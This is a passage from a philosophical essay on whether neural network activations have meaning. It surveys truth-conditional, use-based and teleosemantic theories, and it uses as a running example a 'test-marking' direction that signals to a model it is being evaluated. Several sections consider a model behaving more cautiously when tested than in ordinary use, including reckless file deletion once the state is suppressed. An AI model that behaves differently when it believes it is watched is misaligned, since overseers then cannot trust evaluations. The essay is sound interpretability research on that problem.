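2. A state has a truth condition only if something fixes what its parts refer to or, if it has no parts, what the whole state is about.
3. A truth-conditional theory does not supply that something.
4. So a truth-conditional theory does not, by itself, justify attributing content to any state.

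The claim about parts is the easiest to dispute. Davidson thought that the evidence for a theory of meaning concerns whole sentences, and that reference is whatever we have to assume to get their truth conditions right. On this view, something must still fix the truth conditions of whole sentences, and for Davidson that is the best interpretation of the speaker. Brains need something to fix their content as much as networks do, so this is no reason to think that networks lack content. But it does mean that a label assigning content to a network state needs support from outside the theory.

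### The octopus and Twin Earth

Perhaps nothing fixes reference for a network that has only received text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argued for this view with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

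In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus can manage small talk. When the other islander describes a newly built coconut catapult, a vague compliment is good enough. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has never learned what "bear" and "stick" stand for. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) sets out their definition of meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

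The octopus story is a poor guide to what systems can learn from text, since today's chatbots readily give advice about bears. An octopus that had listened to enough survival experts could do the same. But good advice does not show that the octopus's word "bear" refers to bears. The success of chatbots is direct evidence only of their competence, which is a separate matter from whether their words refer.

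Looking inside the octopus might not settle the matter either. In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had thoughts and feelings about this liquid that seemed the same from the inside. Yet "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. As Chalmers recounts, Putnam convinced many philosophers of externalism, the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings.

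The case is even clearer for neural networks. Suppose we train one network on everything written on Earth by 1750 and another on everything written on Twin Earth by then. The texts match letter for letter. If training starts from the same random numbers and uses the texts in the same order, the networks will have identical weights and, for any given input, identical activations. If externalism is right, an activation direction for water could be about H₂O in one network and XYZ in the other, and no probe or intervention could reveal the difference.

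Externalism therefore limits what interpretability can show, but it also weakens Bender and Koller's argument. If surroundings help determine reference, a network might refer to things it has never perceived because it is connected to people who have perceived them.

### Borrowing reference from speakers

People often borrow reference from other speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, the Italian mathematician. Her use of the name refers to him because a chain of earlier speakers links it to him, even though her only belief about him is false. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language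 model can borrow reference in the same way, because its training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things.

In Saul Kripke's causal picture of names, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, that use of the name does not refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that facts outside the speaker help to fix reference, but they argue that intentions are also necessary and that language models lack intentions of the right kind.

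In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. The intention can be implicit, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she said the word.

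According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has nothing comparable. It represents "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can learn from sequences of amino acids, and nothing in its vectors shows which kind of data it was trained on. They conclude that outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. They accept that readers can still learn a great deal this way.

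The claim about "bat" is true only of the embedding, since later activations vary with context, as they do for "bank". After a conversation about caves, a model might well have a state that separates the animal from the cricket bat and helps to explain why it writes "bat". This is close to what the argument requires of Sita. A defender of the argument could reply that a state can separate two uses of a word without being about animals, since any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But Sita's neurons also have many possible interpretations, and the argument assumes that her concept refers to the animal. Unless we know what makes her concept refer to it, we cannot tell whether the model's state lacks that.

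They also argue that a model is not sensitive to meaning at all. Their example is a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them and produce the same outputs. This is a good objection to Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that training makes a model's outputs sensitive to whether people can understand them. But as a general argument against meaning it would prove too much, because the people on Earth and Twin Earth would also have said the same things about "water", and nobody concludes that their words were meaningless.

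### Conventions and designers

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) defends the view that language models' outputs are meaningful, without claiming that the models intend anything. Grindrod argues that we should judge the outputs by theories of language rather than theories of mind. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, but it does not follow that every later use of a word needs an intention behind it.

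Grindrod develops this with Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add information about it to a shared practice. Consumers rely on that information, as everyone now alive does with Aristotle. On this account, language models are only consumers, but consumers still use names to refer. Evans also required an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement. Grindrod's account explains how a model differs from an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand, another of Putnam's examples. The ant's marks match English by coincidence, whereas the model produces its words because of how people have used English.

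Grindrod admits that ambiguous words are still a problem, because a shared practice may not settle which meaning applies on a given occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar problem for names. They ask whether, if a model's vector for "Muhammad" were shaped mostly by texts about a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model tells another Muhammad his credit score.

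*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The customer's details and the bank's general purposes determine which one. The paper argues that chatbot outputs can likewise be true or false because designers built the system to give true answers, much as a thermostat's display can state the temperature.

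The paper denies that training text connects a model to earlier speakers. It compares training to counting how often "and" appears in philosophy books, which doesn't depend on what the books mean. It bases this partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out the important fact that a model, unlike a tally, goes on to use the words it has learned. The paper itself grants that a copy of a language model that arose by accident, without any human text, would not state truths.

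Designers' intentions and chains of earlier use can therefore both help determine what a name refers to. The chains connect "Muhammad" to the people who bear the name, and the purpose of a banking system helps select one of them. The case for borrowed reference is stronger than the case against it, at least for names and common nouns in a clear context. If a model produces an ambiguous sentence with no context, there may be no fact about what the sentence means.

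### From output words to activations

Even if output words refer, the activations behind them may not, because nobody uses activations to communicate. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) illustrate this difference with a formal model of how people get information from a chatbot. In their model, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and the user arrives at one by interpreting an output. The model includes no corresponding step from an activation to a proposition. A researcher could add one by labelling a direction in activation space, but we would learn nothing about the network from a stipulated label.

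Rhee proposes a way for activations to refer that does not depend on a reader. Events in the world shape what people do and write, their writing shapes a model's weights, and the weights shape its activations and outputs. Activations could then have a derivative kind of reference, spread across many learned relations between words. This plausibly explains where the information in a network comes from. But as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, not every effect of a cause represents that cause. For example, processing text about Paris also makes the computer's fans spin faster, but the fans' speed does not refer to Paris.

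A close tie to a word could make an activation different from a fan. Inside a photocopier, a pattern of electric charge carries the shapes of the words from the original to the copy. If that pattern has any borrowed meaning, it is because each part of it corresponds to part of the text, which is not true of the machine's heat. Similarly, an activation is a good candidate for borrowed reference if past uses of a word shaped it, it occurs when the word or a synonym appears, and it helps produce that word. A direction for Paris might meet this standard.

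The link between a network's states and what they refer to may have to involve many directions at once. Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a single vector is just a bunch of numbers and becomes meaningful only in relation to others. That fits the finding by Chawla and colleagues that two notations for Othello shared an arrangement of directions but not the directions themselves. But an arrangement alone does not determine what in the world a network refers to, since the networks on Earth and Twin Earth would have identical arrangements. Schüle likewise concludes that purely text-based models do not refer to external reality, at least not directly. Borrowed reference is indirect, and it requires both an internal arrangement and a link to speakers.

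Even then, a direction tied to the word "Paris" would have borrowed only a concept, not a proposition about the city or a belief.

### Narrow content

Chalmers argues that interpretability is compatible with externalism. Researchers could include facts they know about the environment in their interpretations, or restrict themselves to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. For thinkers on both Earth and Twin Earth, the narrow content of "water" might be something like "the clear liquid around here". That description picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, but it explains why thinkers on both planets go to the tap when they are thirsty.

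We can think of narrow content as a function from environments to ordinary contents. The same state would have content about H₂O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth. For many purposes, a researcher needs only this function. If a model behaves cautiously whenever it represents its situation as "what people around here call a test", its developers can predict its behaviour without settling what that phrase refers to.

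An appeal to narrow content still requires a theory of content. The description "the clear liquid around here" uses the concepts *clear* and *liquid*, and something has to give the network's states those contents. Further descriptions would raise the same question. If the contents come from the way the network's states interact, we need to know which interactions matter and whether they select one content over another. Whether a state is correct also depends on the environment, so narrow content alone cannot determine it.

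### The problem of grain

Sets of possible worlds are also too coarse to separate contents that must be true or false together, which philosophers call the problem of grain. "2 + 2 = 4" and "91 is divisible by 7" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same set. "91 is prime" and "7 is even" are true in no possible world, so they also share a set. If contents were sets of worlds, a model that mistakenly represented 91 as prime would be making the same mistake as one that represented 7 as even.

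Lewis recognized the problem and called it absurd to say that all tautologies have the same meaning, so he treated intensions as only part of meaning. The usual remedy is to add structure, so that a proposition contains concepts as well as a truth condition. "91 is prime" then differs from "7 is even" because it involves different concepts.

Describing networks seems to require this finer grain. Meng and colleagues' one-way edits, such as the one that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a model, affected one sentence but not another that is true in the same possible worlds. A theory that uses only sets of worlds cannot describe what such an edit changed. Feng and colleagues' binding vectors might provide some structure, since they keep the person and the country distinct inside a larger state. A single direction on its own has no parts that could provide it.

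### What the test-marking state could borrow

The four readings of the test-marking state are not true in all the same possible worlds, so sets of worlds can distinguish them. But the problem of grain remains within the reading that matters most for safety. Suppose a model called Claude represents that someone is testing Claude, but does not represent that it *is* Claude. If content is only a set of worlds, this may have the same content as "I am being tested". Yet only "I am being tested" would give the model a reason to behave differently now. Lewis's indices can capture the difference, because what "I" refers to depends on the speaker in a way that what "Claude" refers to does not.

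But then we have to say who the speaker is. It could be the model's weights, the computation in one conversation, or the assistant character that the model portrays, and the choice affects whether the state is true. Thousands of conversations may use the same weights at once, and if even one of them is a test, the weights are being tested. So if "I" refers to the weights, "I am being tested" could be true in a conversation with an ordinary customer. The safety reading makes sense only if "I" refers to something tied to the current conversation, and the truth-conditional theory gives no reason to prefer that answer.

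Borrowed reference might supply content for the "test" part of "I am being tested". Heidari and colleagues built their direction from prompts that contrasted "AI evaluator" with "real user", so the direction may be closely tied to "evaluator" and related words. Researchers could check this by having an ordinary user ask the model to summarize a newspaper article about AI evaluations. If the direction is strong there, its content may well be a concept of evaluation borrowed from English. But this would count against its meaning "I am being tested", because the article mentions tests but the user isn't testing the model.

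Suppose instead that the direction stays weak for the article but becomes strong in realistic tests that never mention evaluation. That would be better evidence that the state tracks the model's own situation, and it would make the state more useful for safety. But there would be no obvious word to give the state its content. As the state gets closer to what safety researchers want, its content must depend less on English and more on something else, such as how the model uses the state.

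## Use-based accounts: inferential role and signalling

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". If something similar is true of activations, we should look at what a network does with a state rather than at what causes the state or what it refers to. The slogan is too simple, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* points out that hammers and the word "um" have uses but no meaning. Philosophers have refined the idea in three main ways, which differ on whether an activation could have meaning.

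### Practice, role and commitment

Wittgenstein was thinking of shared activities, such as a builder calling out "Slab!" and an assistant bringing one. The word means what it does because of this routine, and anyone who knows the routine can correct an assistant who brings a beam. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), Wittgenstein tied rule-following to custom, training and agreement because any interpretation of a rule could itself be interpreted in different ways. Activations have no place in such a practice, since nobody uses them to communicate or corrects how other people use them.

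Conceptual-role semantics, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block helped to develop, extends the idea of use to representations inside a thinker. On this theory, as Block (1997) explains in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. The role of a symbol inside a computer or a brain includes what the symbol would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

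Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring. Herring have many causes and effects, and may occasionally amuse penguins, but only some of these matter to human dining. Likewise, a symbol's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to reasoning and decisions. Block imagines that a brain contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" in its own internal code. The arrow means "if ... then" if the sentence interacts with others in the right way:

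- With "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- With "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat" and to prevent "Felix is a cat".
- With the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

None of this requires a community of speakers, so an activation could qualify if it combined with other states in a similarly systematic way.

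Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom also explain meaning through inference, but they appeal to the inferences people ought to make, or are permitted to make, rather than those they tend to make. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. If Ana says that the bridge is closed, other people can ask how she knows, point out that her bus will be late, and object if she then plans to drive across. People keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping".

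These norms require a participant who can be held to account, because on Brandom's view commitments exist only where people undertake them and attribute them to one another. An activation inside a network cannot undertake a commitment or give reasons. The model as a whole is a better candidate, but *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models do not qualify either, because their outputs prompt people to keep score of commitments while the models keep no score themselves. This may be too strong, since chatbots withdraw claims when users object, and they point out contradictions in what users write. However, a chatbot usually starts its next conversation without the commitments it took on in the last one, and it faces no penalty for breaking them. Even if a model did qualify, content would belong first to its claims, and an activation would have content only through its part in producing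 and assessing them.

### Meaning without reference

Conceptual-role semantics is therefore the most promising of the three for activations. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used it to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which they say assumes that reference determines meaning. They list meaningful expressions that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". Even for ordinary objects, they argue, role comes before reference. We would recognize a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, even if we had never considered such stamps. They would be stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get them delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

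Piantadosi and Hill also borrow Block's example of the equation *f* = *ma*. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration to one another but doesn't define any of them on its own. Students learn such terms together by solving problems with them. Our thoughts about mass have meaning even though most of us cannot say what mass ultimately is.

A language model could learn roles like these because people used their concepts when they wrote its training text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite two studies as evidence. In one, a model trained only on text recovered much of the arrangement of colours. In the other, researchers matched words across languages without a dictionary by aligning the words' vectors. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but treat it as an optional part of a concept's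 role.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that we cannot tell what a model's states mean from its architecture, training data or objective, only from the relations among its internal states, which makes interpretability research essential on their view. But most of the evidence they cite concerns distances between vectors or success on tasks, and neither is inferential role. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are often close together, but the words support opposite conclusions about whether to put on a coat. Interventions that tested for interactions like those in Block's Felix example would be better evidence.

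Even complete knowledge of the internal relations might not be enough to determine some meanings. Piantadosi and Hill write that a symbol means AND only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a unit in a network has a high value when both its inputs are high, and a low value otherwise. If "high" stands for true, the unit computes AND. With the same internal interactions, it computes OR if "high" stands for false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

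Something outside the circuit has to determine which of these interpretations is correct. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman describes functional role as involving relations to things in the world, including past and future things. Block prefers a two-factor theory, in which internal role determines narrow content and a separate theory explains reference. Millière and Buckner object that Block's internal roles connect sensory inputs to behaviour, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. A model that runs commands and reads the resulting error messages comes closer to having both.

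### Does every change alter every meaning?

If a symbol's meaning is its entire role, any change to that role changes the meaning. Philosophers call this holism. Block asks whether two people mean the same thing by "tiger" if only one would infer that a tiger is dangerous. No two people draw all the same inferences, so it seems no two people mean the same thing, and nobody can change their mind about tigers without changing what they mean by "tiger".

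The same problem arises for networks. When Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they changed the roles of its states for Paris, Rome and the tower. If those states now mean something slightly different, we cannot say that the edited model and the original disagree about where the tower is.

Some philosophers reply that only a few inferences determine a word's meaning. *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block 1996) gives the example of "bachelor", which might mean a man who has never married, whatever else people infer about bachelors. This reply works less well for "cat" than for "and". If only inferences that seem true by definition count, such as from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" and "dog" would have the same meaning. For neural networks, no one has worked out which of a direction's effects would determine its meaning.

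Block suggested replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Fodor and Lepore objected that this raises the same problem again. To count how many inferences two people share, we have to know which of their inferences are the same, which requires already knowing which of their concepts are the same.

Research on networks suggests a partial answer to this objection. Chawla and colleagues found one rotation per layer that lined up the directions for two Othello notations, and the researchers who matched words across languages also started without knowing which words corresponded. Researchers can therefore compare two arrangements without first identifying the concepts in them, provided each arrangement is distinctive enough to allow only one good match. This kind of similarity is enough for most interpretability research, so holism is a manageable problem.

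### Causal role and correct inference

A more serious difficulty is that a symbol's causal role includes mistakes. Block mentions the gambler's fallacy, in which people see a fair coin land heads five times and conclude that tails is now more likely. If every regular step in a person's thinking helps determine what they mean, this step helps determine what they mean by "likely", and it is hard to explain why it is a mistake. This resembles the disjunction problem, except that the mistakes are faulty inferences rather than misidentified foxes at dusk.

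Supporters of conceptual-role semantics could idealize by ignoring some inferential steps, as physicists ignore friction. But they would have to decide which steps to ignore without already assuming what the symbol means. They could instead appeal to the steps a thinker ought to take, but on Brandom's account those norms require a participant in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

Language models raise a further question, about whether their transitions between states are inferences at all. Block describes a version of conceptual-role semantics by Hartry Field, in which two sentences $S$ and $S'$ have the same role if, for every other sentence $T$,

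$$P(S \mid T) = P(S' \mid T).$$

Field's conditional probabilities are a thinker's degrees of belief, whereas those a language model computes with every token are probabilities that certain text comes next. Computing them therefore doesn't automatically give the model inferential roles of Field's kind. After "My horoscope says that", for example, a model may well give a high probability to "today is my lucky day", and this has little to do with whether the day is lucky. Millière and Buckner likewise ask whether the correlations a model learns from predicting text amount to inferential roles or merely simulate them.

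Bad reasoning would not settle this question. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's view that inferring a conclusion requires taking the premises to support it. On this view, a bad inference is still an inference, just as seeing a straight stick as bent is still seeing. The important distinction is between a state that serves as a reason for another and one that merely triggers it.

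Researchers could test whether a cue acts as a reason or a trigger by discrediting it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model becomes cautious when a message mentions graders, and is then told the message was a joke. If it stays just as cautious, the mention of graders looks more like a trigger than a reason.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed the best-known challenge to use theories in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic replies that perhaps "plus" has always meant *quus* in their mouth:

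$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Everything they have said so far fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact makes 125 the right answer rather than 5. The same question arises for any word, and for any rule that a model supposedly learned from a finite set of examples.

One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. This reply seems ideal for networks, because a network's weights determine the probabilities it computes for every possible input. But dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Barman and colleagues tested models on addition and found that they were almost always correct when the numbers were no longer than those in their training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research did not eliminate the collapse, though many improved results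 on longer numbers. If the models meant whatever function they were disposed to compute, their wrong sums would count as correct.

Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule to get worse only gradually, so they take a sudden collapse as evidence that a model has not learned it. This is reasonable evidence about what those models can do, but even perfect performance would not have answered the sceptic. A model that correctly added all the numbers it could process might still mean a function that differs from addition only for longer numbers.

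Kripke's own solution appeals to a community whose members correct one another. An answer counts as correct if it survives that process. Barman and colleagues point out that this process is ongoing for speakers, whereas a model taking a benchmark is scored against a fixed record of past judgments. Users do correct chatbots every day, and posttraining is also a kind of correction. But these corrections target outputs, and they change activations only as a means of changing those outputs.

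Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to networks, but it shows that more data about how a state behaves cannot by itself provide a standard of correctness.

### Two lanterns

Signalling games show how states could acquire meaning through use without anyone understanding them beforehand, and they include a standard of success. Lewis introduced them in *Convention* (1969) with a story from the American Revolution. A sexton watches for British troops and hangs lanterns in a church tower. Paul Revere, who can see only the lanterns, warns people to expect the troops by land or by sea.

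In a simplified version, the two routes are equally likely and the sexton hangs either one lantern or two. Both men get 1 point if the warning matches the route and 0 if it doesn't. Their average scores depend on their plans:

| Sexton's plan | Revere reads one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere reads one lantern as sea, two as land | Revere ignores the lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lantern for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ |
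| One lantern for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Always the same number of lanterns | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two opposite combinations succeed every time. One lantern means "land" in the first and "sea" in the second, and nothing about lanterns makes either convention better. Once the men have settled on one, neither can gain by changing his plan alone. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) sums up Lewis's point by saying that a signal's meaning is just the convention the pair settles into.

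Lewis's players are rational people, but Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that much simpler systems can reach a convention. Suppose both players start by choosing at random, and each success makes the choices that led to it slightly more likely in future. In this two-route game, they will eventually settle on one of the two conventions with probability one.

A neural network resembles such a pair, with its earlier layers as the sender and its later layers as the receiver, and training adjusts both toward the same goal. The sign of the test-marking direction is also conventional, because an engineer could in principle reverse the direction wherever earlier layers write it and later layers read it without changing the network's outputs. The comparison is loose, though, because an activation carries many signals at once.

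Skyrms measures a signal's informational content by how much it changes the probability of each state of the world. For a signal $m$ and a state $s_i$, the change in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s_i \mid m)}{P(s_i)}.$$

The signal's content is the list of these values for all the states. If one lantern means "land", seeing it raises the probability of land from ½ to 1, which is 1 bit, and lowers the probability of sea to zero, which is minus infinity. Under the opposite convention, the two values swap places. The total quantity of information is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each state given the signal:

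$$I(m) = \sum_i P(s_i \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s_i \mid m)}{P(s_i)}$$

This comes to 1 bit under both conventions, so the quantity alone cannot show which message the lantern carries.

Real signals are noisier. Suppose that one conversation in ten is a test, and that the test-marking state is strong in 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary conversations. A strong state then raises the probability of a test from 10% to about 31% (about 1.6 bits) and lowers the probability of ordinary use from 90% to 69% (about −0.4 bits). The average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.24 bits. For Skyrms, a signal has propositional content when it rules some states out. This signal rules out neither testing nor ordinary use, so on his account it carries information about testing but does not mean "this is a test".

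The measure also depends on how we divide up the possible situations. In Lewis's game, the rules specify two routes, but for a network, researchers could calculate a state's content about tests and ordinary use or about formatted and unformatted text. Denamganaï notes that what a message has to distinguish depends on the alternatives the receiver faces. To show whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle", a game needs a varied set of blue targets rather than a single blue circle. If every test during training was a multiple-choice benchmark, and the same responses suited all text in that format, success never depended on distinguishing tests from other text formatted that way. The signal may then have no content precise enough to separate "test" from "benchmark formatting".

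### Reports and instructions

Even after the sexton and Revere have settled on a convention, one lantern could mean "the troops are coming by land" or "warn people to expect them by land". The state and the act always occur together, so the two readings fit equally well. Skyrms's measure doesn't distinguish them either, because one lantern raises the probability of both the land route and a land warning from ½ to 1.

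Lewis suggested that the signal is more like a report if Revere decides what to do in light of what he learns, and more like an instruction if the sexton decides and Revere carries out the decision. A report can also lead people with different goals to act differently. A commuter who hears "the bridge is closed" will take another road, while a repair crew will go to the bridge, but "turn back" calls for the same act from both.

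The distinction between reports and instructions matters for interpretability because beliefs resemble reports and intentions are closer to instructions. If a network's later layers always respond to a state in the same way, there may be no fact about whether that state is a report or an instruction.

### What the test-marking state leads to

According to conceptual-role semantics, the content of the test-marking state depends on everything it leads to, including any change in how the model behaves when tested. This could help explain the word "I" in "I am being tested". A model that doesn't represent that it is Claude has a reason to act differently if it thinks "I am being tested", but not if it thinks "Claude is being tested". A state that changes the model's own behavior therefore has part of the role of a thought about the model itself, while a state that affects only what the model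 writes about tests lacks that part.

But a state that changes a model's behaviour could also be an instruction. If the state makes the model more careful about deleting files, it could mean "I am being tested" or "be careful". To distinguish these, researchers could strengthen the state in two settings, telling the model in one that graders reward caution and in the other that they reward speed. If the state means "I am being tested", a model that is trying to score well should become more careful in the first setting and faster in the second. If the state means "be careful", the model should become more careful in both. The experiment would show little about a model that wasn't trying to score well.

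The answer affects what we can learn from suppressing the state. Suppose researchers suppress it during a test and the model begins deleting files recklessly. If the state means "I am being tested", the deletions are some evidence of how the model would act in ordinary use. If it means "be careful", the researchers have removed a source of caution that might also be present in ordinary use, so they learn much less about whether the model behaves well only in tests.

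Counting behaviour as part of a state's content can weaken explanations of that behaviour. If a state means "I am being tested" partly because it makes the model act cautiously, then it is partly circular to explain the caution by saying that the model represents a test. The explanation is more informative if the state's other effects are enough to determine its content, for example if the state leads the model to predict a score or to look for a grading script.

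Further training raises a practical version of the problem of holism. Suppose developers train the model to behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use, and afterwards the state is still strongly active in tests but no longer affects behaviour. If its effect on behaviour was essential to its content, the state no longer means "I am being tested". If only its other effects were essential, the model still represents that it is being tested but has stopped acting on it. The second possibility is more worrying, because later training might only have to reconnect the state to behaviour for the model to act differently in tests again.

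Researchers therefore need a principled way to decide which effects matter. One option, drawn from signalling games, is to count the effects that make a signal successful. The rules of the lantern game define success, but a network has no such rules. Training is the obvious place to look for a standard of success, because it strengthened some of the network's responses and weakened others.

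## Teleosemantics: content from function and training history

According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function. Functions come with a standard of success. A heart that cannot pump blood has failed because pumping blood is its function. If training gives a network's states functions in this sense, those states can succeed or fail regardless of what a researcher takes them to mean.

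### How functions make error possible

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. On the usual account, pumping is their function because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, which is why animals still have hearts. The thumping didn't help keep them alive. Philosophers call this account etiological because it makes a trait's function depend on the trait's history.

A trait can have a function that it is unable to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it malfunctions and cannot secrete any. A gland that cannot secrete melatonin does not, however, have a disposition to secrete it. A theory based on functions can therefore count some of a system's regular behaviour as mistaken, which a theory based on dispositions could not.

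To repair his informational theory, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state that evolved to indicate cats keeps that function even when a fox triggers it at dusk. The state then misrepresents the fox as a cat, so the disjunction problem seems to disappear.

The problem returns when a creature detects one thing by means of another. Dretske discusses ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them toward magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet can lead them upward instead, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to indicate magnetic north. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the magnetic field.

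This problem is acute for language models that receive only text. Dretske proposed that a state represents the distant thing, rather than a fixed list of cues for it, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. A language model's list is complete much sooner, when its developers stop adjusting the weights, unless picking up a new cue within a conversation also counts as learning.

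### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past its eyes. Most of them are flies, but the frog also snaps at a pellet that a researcher tosses past it. Teleosemantic theories differ on whether the frog's visual state misrepresents the pellet.

Ruth Millikan explains a state's content by looking at its consumer, the system that uses the state. Here the consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past that system succeeded only when the state coincided with food, so the state means that there is frog food, and the pellet makes it false. The state does not have to be reliable. A beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that enough of them have saved beavers' lives.

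In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander focuses instead on the system that produces the state. She argues that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but cannot respond to nutritional value, which is invisible. The state therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and it is true of the pellet even though the pellet isn't food. The state would be false if, for example, a damaged visual system produced it when nothing was moving.

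Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from the tasks a whole system performs. An outcome counts as one of these tasks if natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival stabilised the system's tendency to produce it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to the frog. The frog's tendency to snap persisted because the small dark things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so catching a pellet is a failure. Shea thus agrees with Millikan about the pellet, but does not require a separate consumer. His theory is also the easiest to apply to networks, because it explicitly counts learning from feedback as a stabilising process.

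It is hard to keep contents simple on Millikan's theory. A frog benefits from catching a fly only if the fly is not infected and no crow is nearby, so critics argue that on her theory the frog's state should mean "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Millikan can at least exclude conditions that are always present, such as gravity, because she counts only conditions that vary with the state.

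Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes the disagreement clearer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, and Millikan accepts this result. On a theory like Neander's, it means "red".

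If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will walk toward it. The content Neander's theory assigns to their state better helps us predict what triggers it, and so what the kimu will do next. The content Millikan's theory assigns explains why the kimu have the state, and it implies that the state misrepresents the flag. The two theories could also disagree about the test-marking state. If that state responds to benchmark formatting, but training kept it because it helped in tests, then it is about formatting on Neander's theory and about tests on Millikan's.

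### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce. Training usually adjusts a single network by gradient descent. An algorithm measures the network's error on some examples, called the loss, and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect it. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

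where $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

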